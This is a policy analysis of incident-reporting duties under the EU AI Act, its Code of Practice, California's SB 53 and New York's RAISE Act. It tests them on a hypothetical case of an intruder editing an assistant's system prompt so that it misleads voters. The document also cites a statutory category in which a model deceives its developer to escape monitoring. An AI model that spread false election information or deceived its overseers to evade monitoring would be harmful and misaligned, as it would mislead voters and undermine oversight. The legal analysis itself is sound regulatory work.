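The EU's AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a legal term for risks specific to the most capable ones. The Act presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than $10^{25}$ calculations. The experts who led drafting of the Code assumed the rules would cover 5 to 15 companies, but warned that many more models might soon pass the threshold.

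These companies must protect the model and its physical infrastructure, and report serious incidents "without undue delay", according to a recital of the Act reprinted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. The Code, which is voluntary, gives more detail. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes it as a tool to help companies comply with the Act.

In the Code, the European Commission (2025) lists "harmful manipulation" as one of four risks that every signatory must assess. The description covers the strategic distortion of beliefs in large populations, particularly where people "cannot reasonably detect such influence". A secretly altered assistant fits this description well. But this list covers the risks companies must study and reduce, and a separate list determines which incidents they must report.

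Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), the Commission can demand documents, test models, order changes and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The Commission used these powers within weeks. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that the Commission sent questions to more than 30 AI companies in the US, Europe and Asia about safety, security and how they train their models. The requests followed hacking incidents involving models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (Nemko Digital, 2026) says the Commission did not name the recipients. Commission Vice-President Henna Virkkunen said some providers got no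 request because the Commission was already in close contact with them. A request doesn't mean that the Commission suspects a company of breaking the law, and the answers may never become public.

### Must a provider report a prompt altered for ten hours?

Suppose an intruder edits an assistant's system prompt so that the assistant gives voters false information about an election. The provider finds and removes the edit after ten hours, and nobody is injured. US breach-notification laws would probably not apply, because the intruder took no personal data.

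Under the EU Code, a company must report incidents to the AI Office and, where applicable, to national authorities. It has two days to report serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or for a violation of EU rules that protect fundamental rights. These deadlines run from when the company learns that its model was involved. The first report can be incomplete, according to the law firm act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, but it must record what is missing. A final report is due within 60 days of the company resolving the incident.

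The five-day rule fits the case best, but not perfectly. It covers incidents in which the model's involvement "led to" a serious cybersecurity breach, whereas here the breach led to the model's false answers. But the rule also mentions theft of model weights, in which the model is the target, so a regulator could reasonably read it to cover an attack on the assistant too. A company that preferred not to report could argue the opposite, and could add that the Code covers models, not whole products, and that the system prompt belongs to the product.

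The fifteen-day rule might apply because voting is a fundamental right. But the incident must break a legal obligation that protects such rights, and it is unclear whether a chatbot giving the wrong date would do that. Another part of the AI Act, Article 73, requires reports about "high-risk" systems, according to draft guidelines from the European Commission (2025). General chatbots normally fall outside that category.

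New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, requires developers of the largest models to report a "critical safety incident" within 72 hours to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

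The definition includes unauthorised modification of a model's weights, but only if it results in death or bodily injury. The other kinds of incident are harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control of a model that causes death or injury, and a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. A catastrophic risk means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage. The altered prompt fits none of these categories. Changing the weights wouldn't count either if nobody was hurt, however many voters that misled.

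California's SB 53 leads to the same result. New York amended its law to match California's more closely, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes, and the two laws define an incident in essentially the same way. They differ in their deadlines and in how certain a company must be before it has to report. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that California gives companies 15 days and requires a report only once an incident has definitely happened, while in New York a reasonable belief is enough.

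| Rules | Must the provider report the altered prompt? | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code, as a cybersecurity breach | Probably, but a company could dispute it | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | 5 days after learning of the model's involvement |
| EU Code, as a breach of rules protecting fundamental rights | Unclear | The same | 15 days |
| EU AI Act, for a covered company that hasn't signed the Code | Only if it counts as a serious incident | The Commission and national authorities | "Without undue delay" |
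| California's SB 53 | No | The state's Office of Emergency Services, for incidents that qualify | 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | No | The new office in the Department of Financial Services, for incidents that qualify | 72 hours |

Voters might not hear about an incident even if the company reported it. New York exempts the reports from its public records law, and the new office will publish only anonymous totals, starting in 2028. The EU Code's incident rules require companies to report incidents to regulators, but not to the people who received false answers.

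New York's law may still help indirectly. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework that describes how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised modification by people inside or outside the company. A company that breaks its own framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for later ones. The law doesn't require the framework to mention prompts, but if a company's framework promised that two people would approve every prompt change, the state could penalise the company for breaking that promise.

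If the chief executive had ordered the edit, there would be no break-in to report. The EU bans some AI systems that manipulate people. The AI Office enforces this ban when one company provides both the model and the product built on it, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. An assistant that deliberately misled voters might fall under the ban. But the AI Office would first have to find out about the order, probably from an employee.
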